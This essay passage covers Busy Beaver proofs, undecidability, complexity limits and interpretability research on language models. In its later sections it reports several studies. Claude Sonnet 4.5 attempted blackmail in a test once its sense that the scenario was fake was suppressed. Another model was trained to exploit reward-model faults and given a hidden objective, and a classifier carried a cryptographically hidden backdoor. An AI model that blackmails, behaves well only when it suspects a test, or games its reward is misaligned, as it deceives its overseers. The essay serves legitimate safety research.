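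A five-state machine has ten entries in its table. Each entry has 21 possibilities (five states, two symbols and two directions, or halting), so there are 21¹⁰ machines, about 16.7 trillion. In 1963 Radó called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later solved that case, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the length of a run found the year before. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* announced a proof in July 2024. The program Coq (now Rocq) can check it in about ten hours on an ordinary laptop.

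*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers determined which of the 16.7 trillion machines halt. Most of the machines are variants of others or differ only in entries they never use, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine. If a machine halts, running it shows this. To show that a machine never halts, the researchers usually found a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting situation, and is such that one step from any situation in the set stays in the set.

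Suppose a machine with a single state writes 1 and moves right whenever it reads 0, and halts if it reads 1. It starts with 0 in the cell it is reading and in every cell to the right. After each step, this is still true of its new position, so it never reads a 1 and never halts. This proof also explains why the machine never halts, because it shows that the machine never returns to the 1s it has written.

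Automatic methods of this kind, including checks for simple loops, settled all but 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a repeating pattern. No method can settle every machine, but a limited set of methods and the 13 individual proofs were enough for all those with five states. The complete proof explains much less than the one for the single machine above, because it shows that 47,176,870 is the maximum by going through the machines and gives no general reason for that number.

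### A machine that set theory cannot settle

A machine with more states can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine tests these numbers in order and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so a proof that it never halts would prove the conjecture.

A machine can also search for a contradiction in a theory. Mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). Suppose a machine lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts, because that would amount to proving ZF's own consistency.

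Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit Turing machine of this sort, with 7,910 states. The number has since dropped a great deal, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
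| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The list is partly self-reported, but the last three entries link to proofs that Rocq can check. One way to save states is to replace ZF with a simpler theory that is consistent if and only if ZF is. Wade's machine leaves out one of ZF's axioms, and the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only one pattern for generating axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon.

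Adding the axiom of choice to ZF, as many mathematicians do, doesn't change which machines we can prove will never halt. So standard set theory can determine whether each machine with five states halts, but it can't do this for every machine with 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it already fails for some machine with 20 states.

The six-state machines are still open. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), counted 1,214 unsettled machines at the end of February 2026. In September BusyBeaverWiki reported that the number solved had clearly risen, largely because of AI solvers. A system from Google DeepMind and Cambridge has since found compact arithmetical rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them correct with the proof checker Lean, according to the Russian report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). Each rule covers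 many steps at once, but nobody yet knows whether these machines halt. So even a correct and much shorter description of a machine may not tell us whether it halts, which is what we most want to know. That doesn't make the question unanswerable, as Brady's prediction about five-state machines shows.

### What a new axiom adds

ZF cannot prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but ZF with the extra axiom "ZF is consistent" can prove it easily. The stronger theory also gives a good explanation, which is that the machine runs forever because it is searching for a contradiction in ZF and ZF has none.

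This helps only people who accept the axiom. Someone who thinks ZF's axioms are true of sets already has a reason to accept that ZF is consistent, because true statements can't contradict one another. But if someone else doubts that infinite sets make sense, the new axiom assumes what they doubt. Both people can accept every entry in the machine's table and still disagree about what the machine will do.

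If the machine is still running after a million steps, or any other particular number, ZF can prove this, because the proof only has to follow the run. But ZF cannot prove the general statement that the machine is still running after every step, which is the sort of pattern people usually want explained.

The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so there is also a machine whose behaviour it cannot settle. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine, and even a much stronger set theory cannot settle whether it halts. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a report of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. A person who accepts only New Foundations cannot prove that this machine runs for ever. The machine isn't a new record for ZF, because ZF can prove that New Foundations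 is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts.

### Magnets that compute

Gu and colleagues argue that physical systems can be undecidable too. They study the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet in which each point of a square grid has a *spin* of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its neighbours. They ask about its *ground state*, the arrangement of spins with the least energy.

Suitable interactions can make the ground state carry out a calculation. Suppose two neighbouring spins, s and r, have the energy

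E = s + r − 2sr

This is 0 if the spins are equal and 1 if they differ, so in the ground state r is a copy of s. Gu and colleagues design larger blocks that do logical operations in the same way. They fit the blocks together so that successive rows represent successive steps of a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting pattern.

They then add "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1 depending on the cell they represent. The lattice's overall magnetisation now depends on the proportion of live cells over the whole history of the automaton, which no algorithm can compute in general. So no general method can work out the magnetisation from the interactions. For any theory, there must also be some lattice whose magnetisation we cannot prove from it. Otherwise we could compute the magnetisation of every lattice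 by listing the theory's proofs until we found one that established it.

Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result for quantum materials in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material out of its ground state. As a sample grows, this energy may stay above some fixed amount or shrink towards zero. They showed that no algorithm can always tell which will happen from the interactions between neighbouring particles.

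Both results concern grids of unlimited size. For a finite sample, a computer could in principle check every arrangement of the spins. The unlimited grid plays the same role as the unlimited run of a Turing machine, because a question about the whole grid covers infinitely many rows. Gu and colleagues argue that physicists still need infinite systems to understand real ones. For example, a sharp phase transition, such as the sudden loss of magnetism at a certain temperature, exists only in the infinite limit.

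This is a fair reply, but they also draw a stronger conclusion, that no law about such large-scale properties could be deduced from first principles. That doesn't follow, because the undecidability applies to the class of lattices as a whole, and they accept that physicists have solved many members of it. They also suggest that, where no proof exists, scientists could adopt a value as an axiom based on experiments or finite simulations. But an experiment can't directly reveal the value for an infinite lattice, because it measures a finite sample, whose magnetisation someone could in principle compute.

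Some materials in the model look gapless in every sample up to an enormous size and then turn out to be gapped, or the reverse. Cubitt's result implies that no algorithm can compute, for every material, a size beyond which no such change will occur. If one could, we could find out whether any material was gapped by examining a sample of that size. So in the worst case, measuring larger and larger samples gives no guarantee about still larger ones.

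Undecidability spreads from a system to only some of its components. Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, proves that if a system's behaviour is uncomputable, then any subsystem output from which we could compute it is uncomputable too. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. It doesn't apply to small parts such as a cell in the Game of Life, whose next state can be computed from its own state and its neighbours' states. The undecidable question is what happens when the cells follow their simple rule without any limit on space or time.

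### Proving that there is no shorter description

Von Neumann suspected that the visual part of the brain has no description shorter than itself. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed why such claims are hard to prove. He measured a text's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, in a fixed programming language. Each consistent theory that meets Gödel's conditions has a limit L, such that the theory cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity above L.

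Suppose a theory could prove that some text needs a program longer than 1,000,000 bits to print it. We could write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds a proof of this kind, then prints the text in question. Say it takes 10,000 bits to describe the theory and the search, and 20 more to write the number 1,000,000. The program is only 10,020 bits long, but it prints a text that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000. The theory could also prove that this short program prints the text, so the theory would be inconsistent.

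Yet nearly all long texts have high complexity. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 texts of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. We can be almost certain that a long series of coin tosses has no description much shorter than the series itself, but we can't prove it.

L depends on the programming language as well as the theory. Franzén therefore rejects the popular claims that L measures how much a theory can prove and that no theorem can be more complex than the axioms. L is probably not very large for set theory. The table of the 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits in binary, and the program in Chaitin's argument would have to do only somewhat more than that machine does. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits. It may have no description shorter than a billion bits, but set theory almost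 certainly can't prove this.

Researchers can prove that a shorter description *does* exist by finding one, as they did for the network that adds modulo 113. A failed search is some evidence that none exists, but not a proof. They can in principle prove the more limited claim that no shorter program prints the text within a fixed number of steps, by running every shorter program for that many steps. This claim may be more useful to someone who needs an explanation that is quick to use as well as short, but checking it takes an enormous amount of computation.

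### Finite networks

Many questions about a neural network are decidable because it has finitely many possible inputs. Its weights and activations have limited precision, and it accepts inputs only up to a certain length. To find out whether a model could ever give the password as its next output, we could try every input.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens is

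50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

A computer testing a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 10³⁶ by now. The time needed to try every input therefore prevents anyone from answering the question about the password, even though Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't.

Letting the model write text without limit doesn't by itself bring undecidability back. Suppose it always picks the most likely next token, based only on the last 1,000 tokens. Within about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ further tokens, a 1,000-token sequence must recur, and from then on the output repeats.

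Undecidability returns if the model can also use unlimited memory. Dale Schuurmans proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a language model with an external memory could imitate any Turing machine. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), he and two colleagues replaced the external memory with the model's own growing text. They broke a universal machine down into 2,027 simple rules and checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each one correctly. No general method can determine from the starting text whether such a system will ever stop.

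No method can decide, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it will ever delete a file. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle. We can also sometimes answer it for a particular system. If the software around a model gives it no way to delete files, we can prove that it won't without knowing anything about its weights.

### What certainty costs

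There is probably no general way to check a network that is much faster than trying every input. To explain why, computer scientists compare problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes P as the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time for n objects grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power. For problems in the larger class NP, a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it.

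Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying neural networks whose units replace negative totals with zero is *NP-complete*. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later corrected details of the proof and extended the result to networks with a single hidden layer.

We can see where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and we want values that satisfy two conditions: "x or y or z", and "not x, or not y, or z". A neuron can test each of them:

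first condition: 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)
second condition: 1 − max(0, x + y − z − 1)

Each expression is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the network outputs their sum, the input (1, 1, 0) gives 1 + 0 = 1, and (1, 0, 0) gives 1 + 1 = 2. So the output can reach 2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With thousands of conditions of this form, the puzzle is 3-SAT, one of the best-known NP-complete problems. A fast method for verifying all such networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

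Some estimates of how hard these problems are may have to change. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that it says refutes the hypothesis, and that a version of the proof has been checked in Lean. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Anthropic makes the same claim and that researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs.

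Even if the proofs are right, the new algorithm does not take polynomial time, and verifying networks remains NP-complete. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be very slow. For instance, one that took 2 to the power √n steps for n variables would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

Finding a circuit can be as hard as verifying an output. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the task for simple layered networks. One version is to find the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Testing a candidate is quick, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10⁸⁵ groups of 50. They proved that this problem and many related ones are intractable if widely held assumptions such as P ≠ NP are true. Several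 remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Finding a circuit that works for every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate may then be intractable.

They also found easier versions of the problem. Suppose we accept any circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. We can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the result may be far larger than the smallest circuit. If a network gives its answer whenever neuron A is active, or whenever B, C and D all are, and we delete A first, we end up with B, C and D even though A alone was enough.

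### Worst cases and typical cases

If P and NP are different, NP-completeness means that no fast method works for *every* network, but it doesn't determine how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train. Programs for solving logic puzzles like the one above routinely handle industrial problems with very many variables, although they fail on the worst cases. Existing verifiers can prove, for many individual pictures, that no small change to the pixels will alter a classifier's label. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues report that a single technique settled more than 99.87% of the five-state Turing machines, leaving aside those that merely loop, even though no algorithm solves the general problem.

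We have some reason to expect trained networks to be easier to analyse than the worst case. The networks in hardness proofs contain whatever problem the mathematician chose to encode, while gradient descent can only find weights it can reach in small steps. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs show that trained networks are sometimes easier to analyse, but only for tiny networks.

Hard networks also occur outside proofs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to hide a backdoor in a classifier. Whoever planted it can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input in a secret way. Anyone else with access only to the classifier's outputs would have to break the cryptography to find such an input in a reasonable time. For certain simple networks with random features, the backdoor stays hidden even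 from someone who can read every weight.

Such a network has a short and simple explanation, which the person who planted the backdoor knows. An engineer who has only the weights could derive any single output from them but could not feasibly discover that explanation. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so this doesn't show that most networks are this hard to explain. Researchers can only find out how hard typical networks are by studying trained ones.

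## What interpretability research has and has not explained

Researchers have convincingly explained some outputs of large language models, but nobody has explained a whole large model, or shown by examining a model's internals that it lacks a harmful tendency. How much a result explains depends on the kind of explanation the researchers wanted and how they tested that explanation.

### Four conditions

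Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains what the neural network does by itself, without the software around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Vikrant Varma's theory of grokking fails this condition, because it relies on a hypothetical measure of how efficient each circuit is.
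- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

Together, these conditions require an explanation to be both causal and structural, but they do not require that people can understand it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adds that requirement by defining the field as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

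The first condition limits what the field can explain about a system that contains a model. Suppose an AI assistant keeps notes about its user and refuses to suggest a steakhouse because one note says the user is vegetarian. An account of the network could trace the refusal to the words of the note, but it could not explain how the note got there. Another program might have saved it by mistake.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect similar trouble when software runs a model many times and combines the results, or when several models work together. Similarly, studying each trader separately may not explain a market. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the focus on models as an accident of the field's history and see room for a new field that explains systems.

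### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe these steps:

1. **Build a replacement.** The researchers train a tool called a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's layers of neurons. It uses millions of features, but only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
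2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add an *error term* for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They copy the attention heads' behaviour from the real model's run.
3. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection.
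4. **Prune it.** A program removes nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
5. **Label it.** The researchers read texts in which each feature is active, give it a label such as "Texas", and group features with similar labels.
6. **Test it.** They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 3.5, and a seventh of it comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

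After the second step, the error terms guarantee that the replacement's output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and its average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

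Pruning makes the graph readable but leaves more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Such a graph is at best a partial causal-mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. An error term affects other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what affects the error term, so the chain of causes has a gap there.

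### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

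In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then intervened on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals, but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

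This explains why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and shows some of the steps that led to that answer. It is a causal explanation of one output and a sketch of a structural explanation. It does not show how the model came to associate Texas with Austin, which would require a genetic explanation.

The tests are good evidence that the "Texas" step is real, but some of the other agreement between the graph and the model is weaker evidence than it looks. During an intervention, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph, whatever the model normally does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually alter whole groups of features, check only the direction of the effect, and use the layer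 where the effect is largest.

They also compared the replacement and the real model more broadly, by changing the same activations in both. The effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that the activations changed in exactly the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more reliable about the next step than about a long chain of steps.

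### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it is not an estimate for prompts in general. They also write that even in the successful cases, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method's largest omission is attention. When the model is asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". But it does not show how the model selected 1945, because that depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method copies these attention patterns from the model's actual run without explaining them.

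In other cases, error terms hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusing. This is worrying because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

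The graphs also normally show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude makes up an answer, researchers need to know why these features were inactive. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already knew what to compare.

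Finally, the features may be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. The general "say *during*" step in a simplified graph is therefore a group of features that people put together by hand. Larger transcoders tend to have more specific features.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Harish Kamath, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. This can show why a head attends to particular tokens, but it adds many more connections to examine. Anthropic also released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, which researchers have used on small public models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a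 website for exploring the internals of neural networks, describes replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. Replication by other groups makes it less likely that the results depend on one company's models.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

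One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. In the programming language Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit the researchers found works like this:

1. One early neuron is active at any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
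3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position, and the model outputs the same kind of mark.

The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with average values, but not when they removed the circuit and kept everything else. Across a set of simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training error.

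This is a structural explanation of a behaviour on a defined set of inputs, supported by causal tests. The researchers could also use such explanations to predict mistakes. One model judges how deeply some brackets are nested by roughly averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long text would mislead the model, because it dilutes the average.

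But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the ones studied were far less capable than the chatbots people use. An explanation of a sparse model may not apply to an ordinary model that does the same task, since the two may use different steps. Gao and colleagues began linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the results were preliminary.

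### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the first to planning where to go shopping and the second to controlling one's breathing.

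The researchers found these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. The lens estimates how a small change to this list at a given layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. If a change in one direction tends to make the word "spider" more likely later, that direction represents "spider", even if the word never appears in the output. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*.

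They tested it in several ways, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* and thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a concept to the activations | The model could usually report it if it lay in the J-space, but mostly not otherwise |
| Ask the model to hold an unrelated concept in mind during a task | The concept appeared in the J-space |
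| Replace "spider" with "ant" | The model's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6 |
| Replace "France" with "China" | Answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match |
| Suppress the J-space | The model still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but did badly at multi-step inferences, summaries and rhymes |

In one example, a model with its J-space suppressed continued a Spanish text by Gabriel García Márquez in good Spanish, but said that the language was French and the author was Victor Hugo.

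These results support a causal explanation, because they show that the contents of the J-space affect certain kinds of answer. They provide less of a structural explanation, because the swap from spider to ant does not show how the model gets from "spider" to 8. The swap results alone could also come from parasite features like the false "carry" variable in Llama 3.1. The suppression test makes that less likely for the J-space as a whole, since removing it damaged the model's reasoning, but the test does not check each direction separately. Because the lens identifies directions by words, it is badly suited to finding concepts that people have no word for.

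The comparison with consciousness comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when a "global workspace" makes it available to many parts of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. According to Anthropic's collection of commentaries, the company invited outside experts to comment, including two of the theory's developers. These two, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the paper, but it is not an independent replication. The J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at once, but thezvi reports that Dehaene estimates only about six are really distinct, because many overlap.

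### Evidence from inside in safety reports

The Jacobian lens has already changed how researchers interpret one safety test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads invented company emails that give it an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. The model normally does not attempt blackmail. According to The Decoder, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was reading. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was not real, and the test results alone would have made it look better behaved than it was.

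Anthropic had reported a similar experiment in its *system card* for that model, a document that companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Suppressing internal representations related to being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Both results causally explain an average change in behaviour, but they do not identify the mechanism that leads from "this is fake" to not blackmailing anyone.

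The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) contains a weaker kind of evidence. During training, the model sometimes worked out the correct answer to a problem but kept writing a different one, and in one case the training had mistakenly rewarded the wrong answer. Features that the researchers associate with panic and anxiety were active in such episodes. This correlation doesn't explain why the model kept writing the wrong answer. The mistaken reward is a better explanation, and it is a genetic one, meaning that it explains the behaviour by how it arose.

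### Four claims of increasing difficulty

These results support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What would establish it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A feature influences an output | Changing the feature in the real model changes the output as predicted | Many successful interventions, including on large models |
| A circuit accounts for a behaviour on a set of inputs | The circuit works with everything else removed, and its steps match the network's on new inputs | Single tasks in small or sparse models |
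| An account covers the whole model | It gives the right outputs and intermediate steps for every kind of input | Very small networks, and only approximately |
| A harmful tendency is absent | A sufficiently complete account contains no such tendency, or a method that finds nearly all such tendencies finds none | None for a large model |

A feature can influence an output without accounting for most of it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known faults in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One fault was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model faults changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph indicated that these features made only a small contribution and that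 most of the support for "chocolate" came from features about cooking in general.

To show that a circuit accounts for a whole behaviour, researchers need to know what its parts do on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues could check this for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features by judging them only from sample texts. For instance, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect dozens of features related to refusing a request to be much harder to tell apart, because nobody can list every request.

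The third claim is harder still, because explanations of single prompts cannot simply be combined. Different features may serve the same function in different prompts, and a connection that matters in one prompt may have no effect in another. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features that hold for all prompts. They could interpret many of those for addition, but found most of the others difficult to understand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that existing methods address only parts of the task and do not provide a holistic understanding of networks. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for the prompts they studied.

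The last claim is the one that matters most for safety. A single good example can establish that a model has some harmful tendency, but failing to find an example shows little unless the method would probably have found one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain tendency, and that our method finds it in 30% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to

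(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

With a method that finds 95% of cases, it would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method is in the first situation, and say that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

Researchers can estimate how much a method misses by planting tendencies in a model and asking others to look for them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. This goal, which Lindsey and colleagues also studied, was to please faulty reward models. Three teams discovered it, using features among other methods, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a tendency that develops during ordinary training might be harder to detect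 than a planted one.

Researchers looking for deception would also have to decide what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues list open questions, such as how lying differs from other kinds of deception and whether current models have the mental states these require. A method that detects false statements might miss a model that misleads people with true ones.

### Should researchers try to explain the whole model?

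Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of AI come from our ignorance of how AI systems work. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, by velocityeleven, quotes him calling this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". If a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, testing alone could not settle whether it was safe, so researchers need something like a brain scan that shows a wide range of problems. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he worried that AI might become very powerful before then.

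Amodei's strong reason for wanting such a method does not make it likely that one will be found. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor any other known approach is likely to provide high reliability. He recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several, so that a problem gets through only if they all fail. This works well only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. A check on a model's activations may catch something that a check on its answers misses, as in the blackmail test.

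Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the programme more thoroughly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that:

- After more than a decade of work and many promising methods, the field has produced little that people can use.
- A large model may take up terabytes, and there is no reason to expect that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to understand.
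- Scientists usually study complex systems from the top down. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule.

They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty, and learn to control these directly.

Their argument about compression is a modern form of von Neumann's worry. It is a serious objection to the third claim in the table but much weaker against the second, since a short account of how a model matches quotation marks does not have to cover anything else the model does. Williams and colleagues also deny that the field is objectionably reductionist, because a mechanistic explanation does not have to start from the smallest parts. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, start from words that a model could say rather than from single neurons, and their tests are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott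 recommend. However, researchers who study high-level patterns still face the problem of faithfulness, since they have to show that the model uses the pattern they call "honesty".

Google DeepMind's team changed direction for more practical reasons. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than *linear probes* at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues said they were giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They now choose a specific problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result.

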